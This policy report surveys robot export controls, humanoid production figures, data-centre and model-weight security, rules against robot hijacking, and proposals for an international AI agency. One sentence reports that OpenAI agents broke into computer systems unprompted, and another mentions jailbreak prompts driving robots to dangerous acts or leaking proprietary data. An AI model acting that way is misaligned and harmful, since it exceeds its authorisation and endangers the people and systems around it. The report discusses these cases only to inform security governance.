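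## Tracking and controlling the manufacture of robots

No international body limits how many robots companies make, and none has the authority to count them. The best-known figures on robot installations come from the industry's own association. Liu finds no widely adopted public framework that tracks the deployment of embodied AI and its effects on work.

Customs statistics are the closest thing to an official count of robots. The World Customs Organization sets the product codes that nearly all countries use for trade, and the 2022 edition has codes for industrial robots but none for humanoids. The statistics also omit robots that a company sells in its own country or keeps for its own use. Governments control exports of some robots and parts, mainly to keep them from foreign armies or to gain an economic advantage, and rarely to protect people who work beside robots.

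### The parts of a humanoid and where they come from

A humanoid's joints account for much of its cost. In a typical joint, an electric motor with strong permanent magnets spins fast but with little force. A gear then reduces the speed and increases the force. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute with nearly 100 times the turning force. Where the robot must push or pull, as in a knee, a roller screw can convert the rotation into straight movement. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a force sensor detects resistance.

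The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the strongest common type of magnet. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) finds that China is also strong in robot hardware and lidar, which maps surroundings with laser light. But its robot makers still rely heavily on Western force and torque sensors and have limited access to advanced AI chips.

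| Part | Where production is concentrated |
|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China, overwhelmingly |
| Motors | China, with strong makers in Japan and Europe |
| Precision gears | Japan, with Chinese makers gaining |
| Roller screws | Europe, with Chinese makers expanding |
| Lidar | China |
| High-precision force and torque sensors | Western countries |
| Advanced AI chips | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan |
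| Final assembly of humanoids | China |

China could delay a foreign robot maker by withholding magnets, and the United States could delay a Chinese one by withholding chips. Neither country could easily build a humanoid robot using only the best parts it makes itself.

### How many humanoids companies make

Estimates for 2025 differ considerably. The market research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments at about 13,000, Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installations, and IDC reported nearly 18,000. No full-year count for 2026 exists yet.

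Omdia attributed about 5,200 robots to AgiBot, 4,200 to Unitree and 1,000 to UBTech. Together, these three Chinese companies accounted for roughly 80 percent of its total. It estimated only about 150 each for Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics. Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, at least 30 percent above Omdia's figure. Nobody outside the company has audited either number, so either could be right.

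Output may also be a weaker sign of demand than it seems. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe how Chinese provinces compete to support the industry. Beijing alone has a 100 billion yuan fund (about $14 billion) for AI and robotics over 15 years. They warn that the provinces could duplicate each other's work and waste money, as they did with electric cars, although that competition also helped China become the world leader in them.

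### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international forum for controls on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is not based on a treaty. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, writes in *General Debate Statement* that 33 states founded it 30 years ago and that it now has 42 members. The members listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India and most EU countries, but not China.

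The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods, and update them every year at a meeting in Vienna. They also exchange information about transfers. Each government puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. According to the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, changes may take effect on different dates in different member states. In December 2025, for example, the members removed underwater vision and lighting systems from the dual-use list, but the EU did not make the same change until 20 November 2026.

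Every Wassenaar decision requires consensus, so Russia can veto new controls on goods that its opponents want to keep from its army. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Russian veto stopped several additions, and a growing number of states adopted those controls without Wassenaar's approval, as did the EU. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that EU law lets the European Commission add items only when they reflect commitments its member states have accepted. In May 2025 the member states confirmed that they had accepted such commitments outside the blocked process, and the Commission created a separate "500 series" of controls for the items.

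Following this precedent, a group of states could agree on a robot control and bring it into force without Russia. But unless China joined, the control would not cover the country that assembles most humanoids.

### Which robots the list covers

The robot entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers three kinds of robots. The first are designed for "potentially explosive munitions environments", the second can withstand more than 5,000 gray of radiation (about a thousand times a dose that would kill a person), and the third are "specially designed to operate at altitudes exceeding 30,000 m".

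The *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) repeats these conditions almost word for word and adds robots designed to handle high explosives. National Law Review's list of the November 2026 changes to the EU controls does not mention the robot entry.

| Robot | Does the dual-use entry cover it? |
|---|---|
| A welding arm in a car plant | No |
| A warehouse humanoid run by a general AI model | No |
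| A paint-spraying robot built to work safely in explosive fumes | No, because a note exempts it |
| A robot designed for the safety rules of an ammunition plant | Yes |
| A robot rated to work in a damaged reactor at 6,000 gray | Yes |
| An ordinary four-legged robot that an army plans to arm | No, though the munitions list may cover it after its conversion |

The entry classifies robots by where they can work, not by what their software can do. Its first paragraph, now marked "Not used since 2017", covered robots that could analyse a full three-dimensional scene in real time and change their own programs in response. Governments presumably dropped it because ordinary factory robots were gaining the same ability. Today it would cover many robots with vision-language-action models.

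The American control list still has a broader entry, reproduced in *Classification Details*, for robots not listed elsewhere that can use sensor feedback in real time to generate or modify programs. Most humanoids fit that description, but the entry is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, so it mainly restricts exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The lists also control software specially designed for a listed robot, but that rule does not cover a general model for ordinary robots. Some components are on the lists even though the complete robot is not. Since November 2026 the EU has controlled certain inductive encoders that are at most 40 millimetres across and have a resolution of 16 bits or more, enough to distinguish 65,536 positions in a full turn. A company that makes precise robot joints may need a licence to export the encoder by itself. The new EU controls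 on mid-range AI chips, by contrast, apply only to items designed for data centres, so they would not cover a chip of the same performance designed for a robot.

Adding humanoids to the Wassenaar list would be difficult even if Russia agreed. In 2025 the members removed items they no longer considered militarily significant, and they would probably object to an entry that required a licence for every warehouse robot. A narrow entry would have a better chance, such as one covering robots that keep working under electronic jamming or can carry a heavy load over rough ground. A safety authority would learn little from either condition about the robots in its country's factories.

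### American and Chinese measures

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. It acted under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which gives the department 270 days to report to the president. If the department finds a threat, the president can impose tariffs or quotas. The investigation includes ordinary industrial robots and parts, so it covers far more than the Wassenaar entry.

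In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most radio equipment before it can be sold, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones unless security officials exempt them. Existing models could stay on the market. The commission could restrict ground robots in the same way, because nearly all contain a radio.

China's strongest measures are export controls on materials and the technology for processing them. In 2023 it banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets, which slows other countries that want to build their own plants. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Later that month Elon Musk told investors that the rules were delaying Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military uses. In October China announced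 licence requirements for five more rare earths and for some magnets made abroad with Chinese material, but it suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with Washington.

### Controls for safety and controls for advantage

Governments justify many of these measures as security policy, and some of them are, since a magnet can go into a missile as well as a robot. But "security" can mean protecting people from a dangerous machine, keeping a machine from an enemy, or preventing a rival from dominating an industry. The easiest way to tell these aims apart is to look at what the rule requires a robot maker to do.

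| Measure | What would satisfy it | Would that make the robot safer for workers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A design that meets the safety requirements | Yes |
| Wassenaar robot entry | An acceptable buyer and use | No, though it may keep the robot from an enemy |
| US tariff on imported robots | Production in the United States | No |
| US limits on AI chips for China | A buyer outside China, or a weaker chip | No |
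| Chinese magnet licences | A buyer and use that Beijing accepts | No |

Controls meant to gain an advantage over a rival country can also improve safety. A country that buys all its robots from a rival may be unable to check their software or get replacement parts in a crisis. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think China could become the leading supplier of embodied AI and create a greater dependence than it did with solar panels. That is a reasonable ground for wanting other suppliers, but a tariff does little to establish whether an imported robot is safe.

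The larger harm to international oversight is mistrust. China will hesitate to report its robot output if it expects Washington to use the figures to choose its next target for tariffs or export controls. An international count would have to keep individual companies' figures confidential and bar governments from using them for trade policy, and even then China might refuse. The same problem would arise if American companies had to disclose where they buy their scarcest parts.

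### From 13,000 humanoids to half a million

A simple calculation shows how soon humanoids could become as common in new orders as industrial robots are now. It starts from Omdia's 13,000 for 2025 and from the roughly 546,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2024:

Number of doublings = log₂(546,000 ÷ 13,000) = 5.4

If output doubled every year, companies would make 416,000 humanoids in 2030 and 832,000 in 2031. Starting from IDC's figure of 18,000, annual output would pass 546,000 in 2030 rather than 2031, so the disagreement between the market researchers changes the date by only about a year.

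ISO took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218. In that much time, even growth of 31 percent a year would be enough to raise annual humanoid output from 13,000 to 546,000. If output doubled every year, it would reach 213 million robots a year, more than twice the number of cars the world makes now.

This last figure is not a forecast, and output rarely doubles that many times in a row. Output grew several-fold in 2025, but from a base of a few thousand units, so one large order can change the growth rate. The first five or six doublings are easier to believe because the world already makes more than half a million industrial robots a year by ordinary methods. Those doublings would also be enough to make a standard outdated before ISO replaced it.

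### The argument for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that growth could eventually become much faster than in any earlier industry. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) they describe three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers and reorganise production, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
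2. Robots replace the human workers. Robot factories build more robots and more robot factories, and with current physical technology they could double in number about once a year.
3. Much smaller machines eventually take over manufacturing and could copy themselves in days or weeks.

The argument depends on a feedback loop in which robots build the robots that staff new factories. A carmaker, by contrast, must find twice as many workers when it doubles its factories. Experience should also make each new generation of robots cheaper and quicker to build. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 years in total. Output can't become infinite, so something else would have to stop the growth before then.

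Even the second stage requires a great deal. If an automated economy reinvested everything it made, its growth in a year would be:

Growth = annual output ÷ value of all equipment and buildings − share that wears out

The world economy produces goods and services worth very roughly a third of its capital each year. If all of that output were reinvested and about 5 percent of the capital wore out each year, the capital stock would grow by 28 percent a year and double in almost three years. Doubling it in one year would take about three times as much output from the same capital. Davidson and Hadshar's claim is more plausible than this comparison suggests, because much of today's capital is housing and roads, and robots could keep machines running all night. But the factories would have to include mines, smelters and chip plants, because robots that can assemble other robots but can't make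 the chips for them still depend on people.

### Materials, energy and demand

The materials objection is partly about the quantity of rare-earth magnets available. Published estimates range from about 2 to 4 kilograms per humanoid. At 3 kilograms each, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, or little more than 1 percent of the roughly 250,000 tonnes the world makes a year. Humanoid production would need all of that at 83 million robots a year, which is between 12 and 13 doublings from 13,000. Magnet quantities would therefore not stop humanoids from overtaking today's industrial robots in number, but political restrictions could stop growth much sooner. New mines often take a decade or more to open, though engineers could use weaker magnets with heavier motors.

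Energy would not be an early limit on running the robots. If 213 million humanoids each used 500 watts around the clock, they would need about 107 gigawatts, or 3 percent of the electricity the world generates on average. Supplying the energy to make metals, chips and factories would be harder. Electricity use has been growing at about 4 percent a year, which doubles it in about 18 years, but an industry that doubled every year would soon need its power supply to double every year too. Solar panels give some support to Davidson and Hadshar, because a panel in a sunny place generates as much energy as was used to make it in about a year or less. The industry would still need land, grid connections and permits that AI can't issue to itself.

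Weak demand seems the strongest objection for the next few years. The humanoids at ZhaoFeng's bearing factory take about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker, so one running 24 hours a day would do only about 1.2 times the work of one person on an eight-hour shift. A manager would have to weigh that output against the robot's price and repairs, and against a conventional machine that may do the same job faster. Davidson and Hadshar can answer that better AI would make the robots more useful, and that governments would have military reasons to build them even without paying customers. Subsidies could also keep production growing for some time after buyers lost interest.

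On present evidence, an industrial explosion is plausible enough to justify measuring whether the loop of robots building more robots has begun, but much too uncertain to justify limiting production. An early sign would be a fall in the human hours needed to build a robot, especially if the companies that make its gears and screws also needed fewer human hours to make them.

### What an authority could count

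Authorities could count finished robots, key components or factories. Each has a different weakness.

| What to count | Accuracy | Cost | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished robots | Good if makers report honestly and use the same definition | Low, since makers already keep serial numbers | Sell the robot as a kit, classify it as something else, or leave out units for its own use |
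| Key components | Moderate, because designs differ and other products use the same parts | Moderate, with few suppliers but many customers | Make the part itself or change the design |
| Factories | Good for capacity, poor for actual output | Low for a register, high for regular visits | Spread the work among contractors or convert another plant |

Finished robots are the obvious thing to count, but they need a careful definition. If it covered only machines with two legs, a maker could avoid the count by putting the same arms and AI model on a wheeled base. As in deployment reports, the definition should cover robots whose model can take on new tasks from instructions, though it could exclude those too weak and light to hurt anyone. The count should also include robots that never leave the maker's premises. Tesla is keeping this year's Optimus units for its own testing, so a count of sales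 would miss them.

Counting components works better as a check on declared output than as the main way to count robots. Magnets are unsuitable because cars and wind turbines use far more of them. Roller screws and precision gears have fewer suppliers, although they have other uses too. If one humanoid design needs 10 roller screws and another needs 14, a delivery of 1.4 million screws could be enough for 140,000 robots or 100,000. The calculation becomes more useful once a factory has declared its design and output. If it reports making 20,000 robots with 14 screws each, it should have used 280,000 screws. If supplier records show 420,000, the difference is enough for another 10,000 robots. The factory might be holding the extra screws as spare parts, but an authority would know to ask about them.

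Larger factories are harder to hide. A register of factories would show which companies could expand production quickly, which output figures alone cannot. But a manufacturer could rent space in an existing electronics plant to hide production, and inspectors would need a right of entry to check the declared figures on site.

The best system for now would combine a yearly declaration from each factory with supplier records for one or two scarce parts. It could start with factories able to make more than 1,000 robots a year, which would keep costs low because few companies would qualify. According to Omdia, three Chinese companies made four-fifths of the world's humanoids in 2025, so a scheme without China would miss most humanoid production.

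The declaration should also state the human hours spent per robot and include the same details about the AI model and its updates that a deployment report does.

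## Protecting robots, factories and data centres from attack and theft

A register of robot factories would help an authority check how many robots companies make, but a saboteur could use it to choose a target. The authority would have to keep the register secret, and somebody would have to guard the factories. Security for AI and robots involves three separate tasks, two of which have no international body in charge.

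| Task | Example of a failure | Who deals with it internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the sites where companies train AI or build robots | A thief copies an AI model, or a drone destroys the servers | No body for AI sites, though the law of armed conflict applies in war |
| Keeping attackers from taking control of robots | A stranger steers a hospital's delivery robot | The EU for products sold there, the UN vehicle forum for cars, IEC through voluntary standards |
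| Stopping attackers from using robots to enter a site | A hijacked cleaning robot gets into a server room | No body, though nuclear and aviation rules protect their own sites |

Criminal law fills part of the gap. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its roughly 80 parties to outlaw unauthorised access to computers, and every modern robot contains a computer. A similar UN convention opened for signature in October 2025 but needs 40 ratifications to take effect. For hijacking, at least, Perlo and colleagues' claim of an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI is now too pessimistic.

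### The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Mint's *Decoded* reports that six months later AWS still could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites.

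On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Interfax-Ukraine, citing Scientific American, reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Mint reports that these sites housed three supercomputers with American AI chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. Nobody outside Yandex seems to know how many of the chips survived.

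Whether such an attack is lawful depends on what the data centre does. Kubo Mačák, an expert in humanitarian law, says in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* that the site must contribute effectively to military operations and that destroying it must offer a concrete military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive. An attacker can rarely judge this, because cloud companies do not publish customer lists and can move work between sites. Joseph Jarnecki, who co-wrote the RUSI commentary, thinks the strikes on Russian data centres probably broke humanitarian law.

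A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives extra protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. States could negotiate the same protection for data centres, but a site that runs an army's software would be a poor candidate for it.

Operators have few defences of their own. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Scientific American that most industry standards focus on limiting physical access. A company can shield its generators and cooling units, but aviation law usually forbids it to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission. Many governments have yet to decide whether to make foreign owners protect such sites. According to a commentator quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, the security terms of recent AI deals in the Gulf were mostly meant to keep advanced chips from China, and none covered missiles.

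Copying data to another country is the cheapest protection, as MiroHost's experience suggests, but each extra copy of an advanced AI model gives a thief another place to steal it from. A developer can reduce that risk by encrypting the backup and keeping the key elsewhere.

When a data centre goes down, distant robots whose models run there also stop receiving instructions. A robot arm can simply stop, but a humanoid needs enough software on board to sit down safely.

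### What the nuclear convention requires

The strongest precedent for guarding dangerous sites is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979. It mainly covered material in international transport until an amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to the storage and use of nuclear material within a country. The parties adopted the amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021). This took nearly eleven years because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment first. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 138 parties.

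The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019), requires each state to pass laws on physical protection and name an authority to apply them. The state must also follow twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". Under the most important ones, it should:

- license and inspect sites, with effective sanctions for breaches
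- keep the security authority independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy
- base protection on a current evaluation of the threat
- require more protection where theft or sabotage would do more harm
- make an intruder overcome several layers of defence
- have operators and authorities prepare and rehearse emergency plans

An annex to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material shows how a state can match protection to potential harm. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium fall into the highest category, while 15 grams or less fall below the lowest. A treaty on AI could grade sites by what their models can do, though capabilities are much harder to measure than mass.

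States must also criminalise theft and sabotage, and may not refuse to extradite a suspect solely because the motive was political. A government that learns of a credible sabotage threat in another country must decide how to warn that country as soon as possible.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed recommendations on guards, barriers and access control. They are binding only if a national law or supply agreement makes them so. Since the 1990s the agency has also sent experts to review countries' arrangements, but only at the country's request.

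The Convention gives the agency no right to go further. It places responsibility for physical protection "entirely" with each state, says that a state "may" seek guidance, and lets the state withhold anything that would jeopardise its security. IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under separate safeguards agreements, but they do so to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Governments had reason to limit the agency's role in physical protection, because anyone who learns where the guards stand and when they change shifts becomes a security risk.

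Two of the Convention's exclusions would cause problems in an AI treaty. The Convention does not govern the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict, so an equivalent for data centres would not have applied to the drone strikes of 2026. It also excludes any nuclear facility that contains material for military purposes. A similar clause could exclude a huge commercial data centre because of one military customer. RUSI notes, for example, that AWS hosts Maven, an American military AI system. An AI treaty would do better to exclude only the military work and still cover the building.

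### How ICAO audits aviation security

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has gone further than the IAEA. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention sets security standards, including for screening passengers and controlling access to restricted areas, and ICAO sends auditors to check whether states meet them. According to ICAO's *USAP Principles*, every member state is subject to these audits under a memorandum it signs with the agency, so governments consent in advance rather than separately for each visit. The Nation (Thailand)'s *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025) reports that auditors spent two weeks in Thailand in November 2025, visiting the aviation authority, the customs and immigration services and two airports.

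Only the audited state and ICAO staff who need it see the full report. Other members get two charts, one on the state's system of oversight and one on its compliance with Annex 17. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a faster procedure for immediate dangers, such as an airport that lets people reach departing aircraft unchecked:

1. The auditors tell the state about the problem during the visit.
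2. If an ICAO committee confirms it, the state receives written findings within 15 days of the closing briefing.
3. The state then has at most 15 days to act.
4. If it fails, ICAO tells all members that an unresolved concern exists, without giving details.

If the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) finds a serious weakness when it audits a country, other governments can learn of it about a month later and can demand extra checks on flights from that country. ICAO cannot close an airport, and the audited state decides how to correct its faults.

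ICAO's *The Second Cycle of USAP Audits* reports that follow-up visits after the first round of audits found that states had improved overall, but by varying amounts. ICAO was judging its own programme, and many countries were spending more on airport security anyway after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The audits did at least identify which states needed help, and ICAO offered it to them.

It would be better for countries to consent in advance to audits of their AI sites than for auditors to wait for an invitation. But aviation audits matter partly because countries want their aircraft to be able to land abroad. AI audits could matter in a similar way if governments that export advanced chips agreed to consider the results when deciding who gets access to them.

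### Security levels for AI models

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers behind its behaviour, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. organised cybercriminals and insiders
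4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. those agencies' highest-priority operations

RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach the fifth security level, and that reaching it would take new research. It also advised developers to keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which conflicts with the advice to spread backups across several countries. The levels cover protection against theft, so a site could meet the fifth and still have no defence against a drone attack.

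Google DeepMind's safety framework has since adopted RAND's security levels as targets for models with particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protection meant to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. No developer appears to have claimed to meet the fifth level.

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. California makes large frontier developers publish how they secure unreleased model weights. Neither law names a RAND security level. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Most robot models probably use far less, so their developers would not have to meet the EU's cybersecurity requirement.

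Robot factories get some protection from another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium and large machinery makers as well as data centres. Companies it covers must manage risks to their computer systems and the rooms that house them, and report serious incidents. Security matters most for the keys that prove an update is genuine, because a thief who had them could send false updates to every robot the company has sold.

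### Rules against hijacking robots

Researchers and criminals have already taken control of commercial robots. In September 2025 two security researchers published a flaw in several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots that let someone nearby take full control. A compromised robot could infect others within radio range. In 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and used them to shout abuse at their owners. Perlo and colleagues cite tests in which commercial robots revealed proprietary information in response to simple prompts. None of these cases involved a reported injury, but a humanoid robot can do much more damage than a vacuum cleaner.

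Four sets of rules deal with this danger.

| Rules | Which robots | Main duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most robots that connect to a device or network | Build in security, supply updates and report attacks | Binding; reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots that count as machinery | Protect safety software from tampering | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
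| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, lorries, buses and some other road vehicles | Run an audited cybersecurity system | Binding in countries that apply it |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems, including factory robots | Match protection to the expected attacker | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these laws. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable weaknesses, and must normally supply security updates for at least five years. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have required an outside assessment of robot controllers, but legislators dropped that requirement, so most robot makers can assess their own products. The act also treats a maker's own cloud software as part of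 the robot if the robot needs it to work. An AI model that an independent laboratory runs in the cloud would probably fall outside that rule.

The Machinery Regulation's clause on "protection against corruption" concerns physical danger. Connecting another device must not make the machine hazardous, and the machine must record changes to its safety software. If a separate controller limits a robot's arm to 1 metre per second, the maker must protect that limit from intruders. The clause would not require the maker to keep out a spy who only watched through the robot's cameras.

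UN Regulation 155 uses much the same method as the rules for vehicle software updates. An authority certifies the carmaker's security procedures for up to three years, and the carmaker must report at least once a year on the attacks it has detected. The regulation does not cover walking robots or small pavement robots.

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and sets four security levels, which range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. RAND and IEC both abbreviate their security levels as "SL", but the third level means different things on the two scales, so a mandate that required "SL3" without naming the scale would invite a dispute.

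These rules are poorly suited to jailbreaks. An attacker who prompts a robot to do something dangerous may never break into its software, so the robot could hurt someone even if its security works as designed. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, which cover inputs designed to make a model fail. But the requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, which may not include the model that controls the robot's movements.

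### Robots as intruders

A robot that cleans or patrols a data centre is already inside the security perimeter. An attacker who hijacks it can use it to photograph equipment, block a door or damage a cooling pipe, and the guards may not notice because they expect to see the robot there.

Nuclear law can deal with hijacked robots without an amendment. States must base protection on a current evaluation of the threat, and they can add hijacked robots to that evaluation whenever they choose. The Convention's crimes apply whatever tool the offender uses, but they require intent, so they would not cover an AI system that entered a site without anyone telling it to. OpenAI's agents have broken into computer systems without being told to, though no comparable case with a robot is known.

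Airport rules on restricted areas could cover a cleaning robot. No international rule addresses robots' access to restricted areas in AI laboratories or robot factories. An operator can still treat a robot much as it treats a contractor, by listing the rooms it may enter, logging its movements and keeping it out of other rooms with doors it cannot open.

### Shared rules and secret defences

A common security standard helps countries with few specialists, because they can adopt requirements they could not have written themselves. It also protects other countries, since a model stolen from the weakest site can be used anywhere. But an inspection report lists a site's weaknesses, and anyone who reads it could leak it. For this reason, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) keeps the results of its security audits confidential, although it publishes those of its safety audits.

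For sites, ICAO's compromise is the best available. The requirements would be public and the audit findings secret, and other governments would learn only whether a serious weakness remained. The United States and China might refuse to let foreign auditors into their leading laboratories. They could start by auditing their own sites against a shared standard, though other governments would have to take the results on trust.

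Robot flaws call for more openness, because thousands of robots may share the same flaw and their owners cannot protect themselves if they do not know about it. The difficulty is deciding when to disclose it. In 2023 dozens of security experts objected to the Cyber Resilience Act's early-warning requirement, arguing that a government database of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report if there are good security reasons. A sensible international rule would keep a flaw confidential until the maker has a repair or a fixed deadline passes, then require a warning to every country where the robot is in use. If attackers are already using the flaw to move robots, owners should be told immediately to disconnect them, even if no repair exists.

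## Inspecting and verifying: proposals for an international AI agency

Verification means checking that a state or firm keeps a commitment. The owner of a data centre usually wants the same thing as a security auditor, but a state that has broken a commitment will try to hide the breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies commitments on nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the same for chemicals. No international body does this for AI or robots, though at least 30 governments now want UN members to consider creating such a body for the most advanced AI.

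### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
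2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

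Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders from 20 countries signed the Call at its launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 22 October, 30 countries and the Commission supported the Call, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026).

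The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the Call's first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not explicitly ask for slower AI development. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and urged member states to take up its third request.

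The signatories may not all have the same institution in mind. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". That name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates national regulators without a treaty or inspectors. The third request fits either model, because an institution could "enable verification" just by publishing test methods.

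The institution would cover "frontier AI models", a term the Call does not define. It could presumably examine a frontier model that ran a humanoid robot, but the Call does not mention robots or any other machine. A small model that only moves heavy robot arms would fall outside the Call's scope.

Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries met online in late October and that experts from interested states are now due to discuss possible international mechanisms. Türkiye's foreign minister proposed opening the international network of testing institutes to every willing country and wants countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations, Sabah reports. As with type approval for cars, such recognition would work best if laboratories could repeat each other's tests, which they cannot yet do reliably for frontier models.

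The Call also influenced France's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), issued on 9 November, which cites it and lists verification among the areas that urgently need tangible results. The Paris text concerns frontier models too. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere promised some independent testing, early warnings, and shutdowns when systems go wrong, but that enforcement is unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the text lacks enforcement power. The complaint seems fair, since nobody has yet said who would check whether a company's shutdown mechanism works.

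The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued three days later, did mention robotics. In it, ministers from the two countries agreed only to explore exchanging views on how AI is converging with robotics and other technologies, and what this implies for safety and international governance.

### Other designs for an agency

Researchers had proposed more detailed designs before the Call. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible bodies:

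- a commission that builds expert consensus on AI's opportunities and risks
- a governance organisation that sets standards, helps states apply them and might monitor compliance
- a partnership of governments and companies that develops advanced AI and gives poorer countries access to it
- a joint research project on AI safety, with its own computing power and access to advanced models

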